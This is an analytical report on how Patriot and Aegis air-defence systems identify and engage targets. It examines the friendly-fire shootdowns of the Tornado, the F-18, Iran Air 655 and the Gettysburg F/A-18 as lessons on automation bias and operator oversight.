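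time left to launch = target's time to reach the defended place − missile's time to reach the target

If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and the missile needs 40 seconds to intercept it, the crew has 50 seconds left to fire. A negative difference means the aircraft could reach the airfield before the missile reaches it.

The computer ranks the tracks by priority and other factors in a list called the to-be-engaged queue, which appears on both consoles. In semi-automatic mode, a track's place in this queue is the machine's recommendation to fire. One operator presses a button to start each engagement, mostly in the order of the queue, while the other is responsible for making sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue itself. If it cannot engage the top track immediately, it may go on to the next.

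Responsibility for the result is therefore spread across several groups of people, many of them outside the battery's cabin.

| Setting | Who sets it | What the battery's crew can change during battle |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each criterion | Software developers | Only which of the three sets is in use |
| Volumes and corridors | Usually the battalion | Whether each one is active |
| Jamming and pop-up as hostile signs | Usually the battalion | Whether they count |
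| Weapons control status | Higher headquarters | The crew has the switches but needs orders to use them |
| Defended places and priorities | Usually the battalion | Which places are active |
| Engagement mode | The unit's standing procedures | The mode, within those procedures |

Batteries in the same battalion should use the same criteria. Otherwise, they may give the same aircraft different identities, and a battalion officer has to settle any conflict that the computers cannot.

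### One aircraft under loose and strict criteria

An invented example shows how much these settings matter. A friendly jet is returning from a raid with a broken transponder. The radar first detects it in a hostile-origin volume, as it rises from behind a ridge. It then flies along a safe-passage corridor towards an airfield the battery is defending. The real points are classified, so in this example the system labels a track hostile at −60 or below and an assumed friend at +30 or above.

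Under the loose criteria, the system classifies a track as hostile on relatively little evidence, because the battalion has authorised pop-up as a hostile sign and has not activated the corridor. Under the strict criteria, pop-up does not count as a hostile sign and the corridor is active.

| Evidence | Loose criteria | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Came from a hostile-origin volume | −40 | −40 |
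| Popped up from behind a ridge | −30 | 0 |
| Gave no valid IFF reply | −10 | −10 |
| Is following the corridor | 0 | +30 |
| Total | −80 | −20 |
| Identity | Hostile | Unknown |

The jet does the same thing in both cases, but if the battery is in automatic mode under weapons tight, the jet is eligible for engagement only under the loose criteria. Either ignoring pop-up or activating the corridor would have been enough to make it ineligible, since each alone would bring the total to −50. If headquarters changed the status to weapons free, the jet would be eligible even under the strict criteria, because unknown tracks are then eligible too.

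The strict criteria can also exclude a real enemy, so whoever sets them has to choose which kind of mistake to risk. An enemy jet that took the same route and gave no IFF reply would score −20 as well, and under weapons tight the computer would not put it in the queue.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system divides the work differently from Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, compares the two systems. Instead of the modes that Patriot crews use, Aegis crews control their system through "doctrines", sets of stored rules that they can turn on separately or together.

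| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Send IFF queries | IFF doctrine, within a chosen area | Part of automatic identification |
| Assign an identity | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Remove false tracks, such as weather | Drop-track doctrine | No direct counterpart in the comparison |
| Pick out threats for a person to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic mode |
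| Fire unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic mode |

SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence missile. Like Patriot, Aegis can work at level 5 or, nominally, level 6 of Sheridan's scale.

The main difference is that Aegis automation comes in smaller parts. A ship's crew could let the computer send IFF queries but assign the identities themselves. The watch team also chooses the conditions for each doctrine, so it could restrict Auto-Special to fast, low objects coming from one direction. Drop-track is useful in bad weather, when the radar may pick up a lot of clutter. But its mistakes are hard to catch, because if the computer removes a real aircraft from the display, the operator has no symbol to question.

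The comparison is a good guide to the design of the two systems but not to their current software. Kahn and colleagues took the Patriot column from the Army's 1987 manual and the Aegis column from a 1991 Navy training manual and a 2003 postgraduate thesis.

The Army and the Navy used these similar machines differently. The Army originally advised against using Patriot's automatic mode, but its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. The Navy gave people a larger role. Several officers and sailors on an Aegis ship help to identify a track, and they can do this by hand even while the automatic doctrines are running.

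More human involvement did not necessarily mean more caution about firing. The Navy's 1991 manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and the contact still had not replied correctly, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this rule would use looser criteria than those in the invented example, where a missing reply counted only 10 points against the jet. Both services have shot down aircraft by mistake, but there are too few cases to show which arrangement is safer.

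### What Patriot inherited from Safeguard

Patriot's automatic mode seems to have come from Safeguard, a weapon with a very different job. Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, and the United States deployed it briefly in the 1970s. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the developers had adapted the engagement logic from it. This is one engineer's account as Hawley remembers it, but it would explain why Hawley found automatic mode so different from semi-automatic mode, which was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army's previous system.

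Once Safeguard's crew had given permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. There would have been few friendly or civilian objects to confuse with a warhead, and failing to fire could have meant losing a city. In the firing formula, the probability that a track was hostile would have been high and the threshold for firing very low.

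Patriot works at much lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with airliners and friendly jets. The base rate is often far lower there, and a mistaken shot can kill a friendly crew or a planeload of passengers. According to Hawley, the Army kept the automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War situations, but did not fully grasp how much the change in airspace mattered.

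Hawley thought the engagement logic was too "brittle" for this airspace, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The returning jet, for example, is following the corridor home, but none of the criteria allows for a broken transponder. A person who knew about the raid might guess what had happened, but the computer can only add up the points. Stricter criteria would save this jet but would not make the logic less brittle, because other ambiguous aircraft would then get the wrong label.

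Operators could make up for some of this if they had good ways to intervene. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points", meaning places in the process where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs instead of only starting or stopping it.

The long list of settings in the U.S. Army manual need not contradict him, because most of them affect every aircraft in an area. A crew can switch between sets of points, turn corridors on and off, and relabel tracks, but using most of these controls to spare one doubtful track would also change how the computer treated real attackers.

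An operator can relabel a single track, but this works badly when the crew is merely unsure. If the operator changes a hostile track to unknown, the computer discards the old identity and works out a new one. Using the same evidence and criteria, it may well label the track hostile again. To make the change last, the operator has to label the aircraft a friend or an assumed friend, which may be more than the operator knows.

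In 2003, after a Patriot system had shot down a British jet, commanders improvised by having batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was meant to give commanders a second look at each target, but it did not prevent another mistaken shootdown.

### A catalogue of 28 systems

Patriot and Aegis are the best-documented examples of a large group of weapons. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, which protect a ship or base at ranges of up to about 15 kilometres. Another eleven, including Patriot, Israel's Iron Dome and Russia's S-400, defend a wider area. The other six, including the missile-defence version of Aegis, are mainly for use against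 ballistic missiles. The categories overlap, since Patriot also engages ballistic missiles and Aegis also engages aircraft.

Bode and Watts divide the work of all these systems into three stages: detecting and assessing targets, prioritising them, and engaging them. Human operators take part in the first and third stages. In the second, the computer ranks the targets by its stored parameters, much as Patriot's does when it builds its queue.

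For each system, they describe the automated functions and how upgrades have changed them. Where they can, they also record how quickly the system responds and how many targets it can handle at once (reportedly up to 36 for the S-400). They use these two figures as rough indicators of automation, because air defence has been automated mainly to deal with more targets faster than people can. They conclude that many small upgrades have gradually reduced the part people play in some targeting decisions.

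This conclusion is plausible, but the catalogue is better evidence of what the machines can do than of how crews use them. The rules of engagement are mostly secret, and a military that owns a system with an automatic mode may seldom turn it on. A high target capacity also does not show how much control the operator has.

Bode and Watts, who support a treaty on autonomous weapons, chose the systems in their catalogue to cover each type and the leading developers. They deliberately included some that had shot down airliners and others that campaigners had considered unproblematic. Because the catalogue is not a random sample, it cannot show how common a feature is among air-defence systems in general.

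Bode and Watts worked from open sources, including press releases and manufacturers' marketing, and did not observe the systems in use. They warn that companies and governments may overstate or understate what a system can do and are unlikely to publicise failed tests. Even the word "autonomous" sometimes means only that a unit can operate without the rest of its network. They call their entries indicative rather than definite.

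One example is an upgrade to Crotale, a French short-range air-defence system. Thales, which makes and sells the system, claims that its new infrared camera lets operators distinguish a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. If this is true, the camera gives the crew a second way to identify aircraft that does not depend on the radar.

Artificial intelligence presents a similar difficulty. Bode and Watts cite a 2016 news report that the Goalkeeper, a naval gun system, could detect and switch between targets faster after an upgrade, partly because of "new algorithms". They also quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that many weapons had contained artificial intelligence 15 or 20 years earlier. Neither statement shows that these systems had learned from data how to identify aircraft. New algorithms can be handwritten rules, and Hill may have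 counted such rules as artificial intelligence.

With Patriot's points system, a battalion's officers can see that pop-up counts as a hostile sign and turn it off. If the system instead used a classifier trained on thousands of recorded tracks, much of that control would pass to the people who chose the recordings, and there might be no separate pop-up setting to turn off.

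## Crews that believed a wrong machine and a crew that misread a right one

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British jet that was returning from Iraq with a faulty transponder. Eleven days later, a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F-18. In both cases the computer reported an enemy missile that did not exist, and soldiers acted on the report. By contrast, the Aegis system on the cruiser USS Vincennes tracked an airliner correctly in 1988, but the crew believed it was a fighter coming to attack them.

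### The Tornado

The British jet, a Tornado, was flying back to Ali Al Salem air base as the second of a pair. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

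The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, adds that the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The same installation had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, so the crew had recent evidence that the system worked. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the computer classified it. The flight of the battery's missile would account for some of the difference from the one-minute figure, and the time the crew took to notice and query the track may account for the rest.

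The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Somebody had set this design parameter long before the war, and the crew could not have seen its effect by looking at the symbol.

Their IFF query was also a weak check, because the computer had already taken the missing reply into account. Several other safeguards failed too.

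| Possible safeguard | Why it did not save the Tornado |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Checks around take-off | Ground crew found no fault, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported none |
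| Cockpit warning | Some power failures may not have triggered one |
| Procedure for a failed transponder | The aircrew had to know about the failure to use it |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery |
| The route home | Its planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account |

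Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". That is true, but some causes mattered more than others. The board was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. It was less clear that Mode 1 codes would have helped, because a power failure could have silenced the whole transponder.

Waiting might have saved the Tornado, since the board believed the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have got the soldiers killed if the missile had been real.

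In the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew decided to fire. Human approval did not prevent the mistake, because most of what the crew could see supported the machine. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

### The F-18 and an order to get ready

When Patriot destroyed the F-18 on 2 April, batteries were already keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could check each target a second time.

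According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director in the battalion's cabin ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired once it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot, in the heat of the moment, what the order would do.

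Because the system was in automatic mode, the order to bring the launchers to ready was the last human decision before the launch, and the person who gave it thought it was only a preparation. In semi-automatic mode, a person would have had one more decision to make. The standby rule gave commanders a second look only if everyone who could order launchers to ready remembered that the order also gave permission to fire.

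There was no ballistic missile for the PAC-3 interceptor to hit, and its seeker found the F-18 instead. The pilot died. Hawley has never believed that the crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. Even identifying the F-18 perfectly might not have saved it, because the crew were shooting at a different track.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board concluded that there was enough evidence to do so after the missile left the launcher. Hawley objects that this was "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. He argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and what their commanders and the prevailing belief in the system encouraged.

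Hawley is probably right about the missed abort. The director would have had to notice an unintended launch, doubt a track the computer presented as real, and stop the missile before it arrived. The board's evidence is secret, however, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning signs were. Hawley's defence is less convincing for the order itself, since a tactical director needs to know what the batteries will do in their current mode. But the procedure was only days old, and it gave one phrase two very different meanings.

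### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the invasion. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews were therefore usually right to trust the machine against ballistic missiles.

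Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the Board estimated that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two false classifications on average.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a fratricide rate of 18 per cent for American Patriot units, which fired in 11 engagements and hit friendly aircraft in two of them. MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities into account when developing equipment.

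Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which is the better figure for a pilot judging the danger from the batteries. A crew that has just seen a missile symbol should put the chance that it is wrong closer to the 18 per cent. If the symbol has a 9 in 11 chance of being right, the crew should fire under the firing formula unless killing a friendly crew would be more than four and a half times as bad as letting the missile through.

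Even this figure combines two functions that deserve different amounts of trust. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. These numbers are far too small to give reliable error rates, and they exclude any false alarms on which crews held their fire.

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radar aircraft did not share information well enough to give every unit the same picture. Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly jets.

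The Board also counted a third incident, in which the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt. Mistaken identity was a problem across the coalition, including among people who were not following Patriot's recommendations.

To deal with Patriot's part in the problem, the Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. This would have helped with the F-18, where an order that was not meant to cause a launch led to an automatic one. It would have helped less with the Tornado, where the crew had a decision to make but little information with which to challenge the machine. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

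### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's military used the same airport, and the Americans believed F-14 fighters were based there. The cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which compared the ship's data recordings with what the crew remembered and reported. According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily along a commercial air route and transmitted a civilian transponder code. The crew had reported an F-14 descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

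The F-14 identification seems to have started with a real signal. An operator saw a military IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s. The operator had pointed the query at the airport and did not move it with the airliner, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft still at Bandar Abbas. Another sailor checked a list of commercial flights but missed Flight 655, which had left late. The ship sent radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots could not hear.

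The supposed descent is harder to explain. The large displays in the ship's combat centre showed the aircraft's position and heading, but not its altitude. An operator had to read the altitude as a number on a smaller screen and compare it with earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, labelled it 4131. When the ships' computers matched the two tracks, they kept 4131. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft descending elsewhere in the region. According to a widely repeated explanation, the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474 and received information about the wrong aircraft.

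This would account for the reported descent, but Fogarty's inquiry put more emphasis on stress. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship was manoeuvring sharply in a gun battle, and the crew expected aircraft to support the gunboats. The inquiry thought crew members might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. For example, a sailor who has already heard an aircraft called an F-14 may read ambiguous numbers as signs of an attack.

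Sides was tracking the same aircraft and exchanging data with Vincennes. The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing and was not using an attack radar, and concluded that it was not a threat. So a crew could have read the situation correctly at the time, but comparing the two crews is unfair because Sides was not in the gun battle.

The crew of Vincennes thought Aegis showed an F-14 descending. The system's data actually gave them good reason to hold fire, but nobody seems to have decided that Aegis was wrong and that their own judgement was better. Although the case can look like a failure to trust a machine enough, calling it algorithm aversion would be a mistake, because people can reject a machine's information only if they know what it is.

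Bode and Watts treat Flight 655 as one of four cases in which the interaction between people and air-defence systems failed. They argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, operators need to understand how the system works and what is happening around them, and be able to question the machine's assessment. The crew of Vincennes had trouble with all three. They did not notice that a number now referred to another aircraft, they had lost track of what was in the air, and they had very little time to check.

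This explanation fits the evidence better than under-trust does. Telling the crew to trust Aegis more would not have helped them notice the new track number or see a climb on a screen that showed only one altitude at a time. But the display cannot be the whole explanation, because Carlson reached the right conclusion with the technology of the day. The display probably made a mistake much more likely in a crew already under attack.

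The inquiry led to recommendations that the large displays show more clearly an aircraft's altitude and whether it was climbing or descending. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers built a prototype display that plotted an aircraft's altitude over time and listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. An officer who believed a track was hostile would also see the evidence against that.

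### USS Gettysburg

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, local time. The ship was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The American strikes began at about 5 p.m. by the investigators' clock. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the ship lost Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders sent jets from the strike to help defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

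The jets later headed back to the carrier. Some messages about their return went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets still in the air were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship's IFF system, which should have identified them, was not working properly.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several kinds of intermittent IFF faults, including old replies that stayed on the display and replies that the system failed to match with other data. The sailors on duty did not know about these faults. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An early-warning plane overhead was having radar trouble too.

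The crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile and fired. The pilot and the weapons officer saw the ship's missile turn towards them, and they ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18, whose pilot tried to outrun the missile. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The crew targeted a third jet but did not fire.

By then somebody had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The crew either did not hear the calls to cease fire or did not act on them.

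Both accounts treat the shot as the captain's decision, and neither indicates that Aegis fired automatically. They leave open whether the computer or a person first identified the jets as missiles. The Navy removed many of the conclusions from the public version of the investigation, so it is hard to tell how far the crew was following a machine's recommendation.

The evidence is clearer that they trusted equipment that had failed. Investigators cited the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis.

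The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions too little training together, too little "forceful backup" for decision-makers on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group, but not IFF or Link 16. The human problems were real, since Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. But someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that better teamwork would have been enough.

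The investigation concluded that Hodges's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", but that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

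Three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest missiles fired from the ground. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

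The US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Toropin (2026) adds in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon now intends to use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire".

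Neither incident is good evidence about automated air defence on land or at sea, because the F-16 was shot down from the air and the F-15Es may have been too. Adding these four aircraft to the record of systems such as Patriot and Aegis would be a mistake.

### What a missing reply is worth

Neither the crew that shot down the Tornado nor the crew that shot down the F/A-18 over the Red Sea received a friendly IFF reply. How suspicious they should have been depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Suppose that one object in 100 is hostile and that hostile objects never reply. An object that does not reply then has about a 50 per cent chance of being hostile if 1 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, but only about a 2 per cent chance if half of them fail to.

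The display may look the same whether or not the IFF system is reliable, so an operator who does not know that it is unreliable will treat weak evidence as strong. This makes fault reports valuable. The sailors on Gettysburg needed to know about the problems that others on the ship had already noticed, and the Patriot crew needed to know how badly Mode 4 had performed in exercises.

In most of these cases, someone outside the crew also had information that could have prevented the shot. Air planners knew Tornados would be returning to Kuwait. Carlson knew the aircraft near Vincennes was climbing. People on Truman were expecting their own jets. But the information either did not reach the person deciding whether to fire or arrived in a form they could not use in time.

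The crews also had recent reasons to expect an attack. The Patriot installation had engaged a real missile the day before, Vincennes was in a gun battle, and the Houthis had just fired at Gettysburg's group. Expecting an attack was sensible in each case, because the base rate of hostile tracks was higher than usual. But the crews risked counting that expectation twice if they also let it lead them to read ambiguous evidence as hostile.

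### Judging a decision after the outcome

Cases like these give a distorted picture of how crews and machines perform, because investigators mostly study the shots that went wrong. No board of inquiry asked whether the crews who destroyed nine Iraqi missiles had trusted Patriot too much. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of fratricide "close calls" in the 1991 Gulf War, but these received much less attention than the two losses in 2003.

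Holding fire can also be fatal. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the crew failed to defend the ship. Crews in the Gulf the following year, including that of Vincennes, knew what could happen if they waited too long. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) imagines a similar disaster in the South China Sea. The captain of an Aegis destroyer requires human approval before the ship can fire, and supersonic missiles hit it within seconds of the alarm. An imagined case can't show how often this would happen, but an inquiry into such an attack would probably criticise the captain for not trusting the automation.

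Hindsight then affects how investigators judge the decision. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them a particular outcome. Those people thought the outcome had been more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who knows that a track was false may likewise find the signs far more obvious than they were to the tactical director.

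Inquiries can reduce the problem by judging people on what they knew at the time, but their standards differ. The Vincennes inquiry largely accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, and he received no punishment. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges's decision against "the totality of information available" to him. That test is much harder to meet, because information can be available on a ship without reaching the captain. The investigators found that Hodges's team had been unable to help him regain awareness of the situation.

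A fairer test would show other officers the same displays, mixed with engagements in which the missile was real, without telling them the outcomes. If most of them aborted the shot at the false track and allowed the others, the Army board would have had a strong case for its reprimand. If they allowed every shot, or aborted the shots at real missiles too, Hawley would be right that the evidence became clear only afterwards.

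Hawley's own account is open to the same suspicion, because he called the 2003 shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen" with the benefit of hindsight. But he had warned about the misuse of automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. One accurate prediction is limited evidence, because people tend to forget the warnings that did not come true.

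The Army's own tests are better evidence. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. This kind of mistake was knowable beforehand, but the soldiers who had a minute to decide about the Tornado had learned to trust the machine.

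## Why operators cannot judge a recommendation that surprises them

A recommendation surprises an operator when it conflicts with what the operator believed about a track. Either the machine has detected something the operator missed, or the machine is wrong. The two cases can look identical on the screen. In 2003, Patriot displayed the false track that led to the loss of the F-18 as a ballistic missile, just as it displayed the nine real missiles.

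To tell whether a surprising recommendation is right, an operator needs to know the criteria behind it, know the conditions in which those criteria fail, or have evidence from outside the machine. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of this knowledge or evidence.

An operator's disagreement with a machine is some evidence that the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine identifies 97 per cent of tracks correctly, an operator identifies 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a track can only be hostile or friendly, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the machine is right in 9.7 per cent of all cases (0.97 × 0.10), and only the operator is right in 2.7 per cent (0.03 × 0.90). The machine is therefore right in about 78 per cent of disagreements, compared with 97 per cent of all cases. If mistaking a friendly track for a hostile one is as bad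 as the reverse, the operator should still defer to the machine, but will then be wrong in more than one disagreement in five and cannot tell which ones.

Experienced operators may also explain away data that surprises them. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of US Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. They first formed an idea of what kind of aircraft they were looking at, then checked cues such as its origin, IFF reply and altitude against what they expected from that kind. Unexpected data could change how threatening they thought the aircraft was, but the researchers found no sign that it changed their minds about what kind of aircraft it was. Instead, they fitted the data into their first idea, and in about 36 per cent of such cases they offered an explanation for the mismatch.

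### What crews do not know, and why

Crews lack some information because it is secret. The Army kept the point values that Patriot uses to identify aircraft in a classified manual, presumably because an enemy who knew them could plan a flight that the computer would label friendly. The Army can solve this problem without publishing the values by showing them to soldiers with the right clearance. But a crew that knew which score made a track hostile would still need to know what had produced a particular track's score.

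Crews may also not know about faults that their own service has already found. According to Bode and Watts, the Army responded to Patriot's known problems with classifying tracks by repeatedly promising a technical fix, instead of explaining the weakness to operators. Explaining it would have taken little effort, but the warning would have had to be specific. Crews who know that Patriot may mistake a jet descending towards the radar for a missile can tell when to be suspicious, whereas a general warning that it sometimes misclassifies aircraft applies equally to every track on the screen.

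Disclosure helps much less when the rules are too complicated to follow. Bode and Watts cite a count of more than 3.5 million lines of code in Patriot's air battle management software. Even the settings in the Army's public manual combine in too many ways to remember. There are three sets of points, three weapons control statuses and two engagement modes, and a unit can separately choose whether to count jamming and whether to count pop-up, which makes 72 combinations. Adding ten corridors or volumes of airspace that the crew can switch on and off separately would raise the total to more than 73,000.

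No operator could work through these rules by hand in the minute that the Tornado's attackers had. The computer could list the criteria that produced a particular score, so this is partly a problem of display design. CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* points out that people already tend to overtrust highly complex systems, so crews will not necessarily become more careful because a system is hard to follow.

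Operators' knowledge also goes out of date. The Army has upgraded Patriot several times since 1988, and an operator who learned an earlier version may be confidently wrong about the current one. Procedures can change even faster. The practice of keeping launchers on standby was only days old when it contributed to the loss of the F-18. Disclosure can solve this problem if crews hear about each change promptly and have time to practise with it.

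Surprising recommendations are harder to judge when the software continues to learn in service. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) argues that operators of such systems would need extra training to keep their understanding and expectations up to date. But someone would first have to work out what had changed, and even the developers might know only that the system's test scores were different. A military could avoid much of this problem by freezing the software between updates and testing each new version before crews used it.

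### Patriot crews before 2003

Much of the ignorance in Patriot crews came from the way the Army trained and assigned them. Before the invasion, according to Hawley, training concentrated on certifying soldiers quickly so they could join their unit's crew rotation. The Army judged the training by whether soldiers could carry out set procedures. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem solving. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they had spent long enough at the console to become really proficient. Bode and Watts note that the second lieutenant who decided to fire at the Tornado was 22 and fresh out of training.

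Rote drills teach a soldier what to do when a missile symbol appears, but not what else might have caused the symbol. Hawley argues that this makes operators "brittle" in the same sense as the software, because both do badly in situations they were not prepared for. Better manuals would not have solved this, because operators need to know how the control algorithms lead to the system's actions in order to intervene well, and Hawley thinks they can only develop that expertise through long practice with difficult cases.

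The Army changed its training after 2003. Trainees learned to query the system to confirm or contradict its classification of a track, and they practised with incidents like the two shootdowns. But the courses did not become much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests of Patriot's software upgrades. They were particularly common when a test departed from its script and crews faced something they had not seen before. This suggests the crews had learned to handle the known failures without learning enough about the system to recognise new ones.

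### Classifiers without written criteria

A classifier that has learned from examples, by contrast, has no list of points to disclose. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the classifier's answers match the correct labels on recorded tracks. The developers could publish all of those numbers and still be unable to explain in words why the classifier labelled a particular track hostile.

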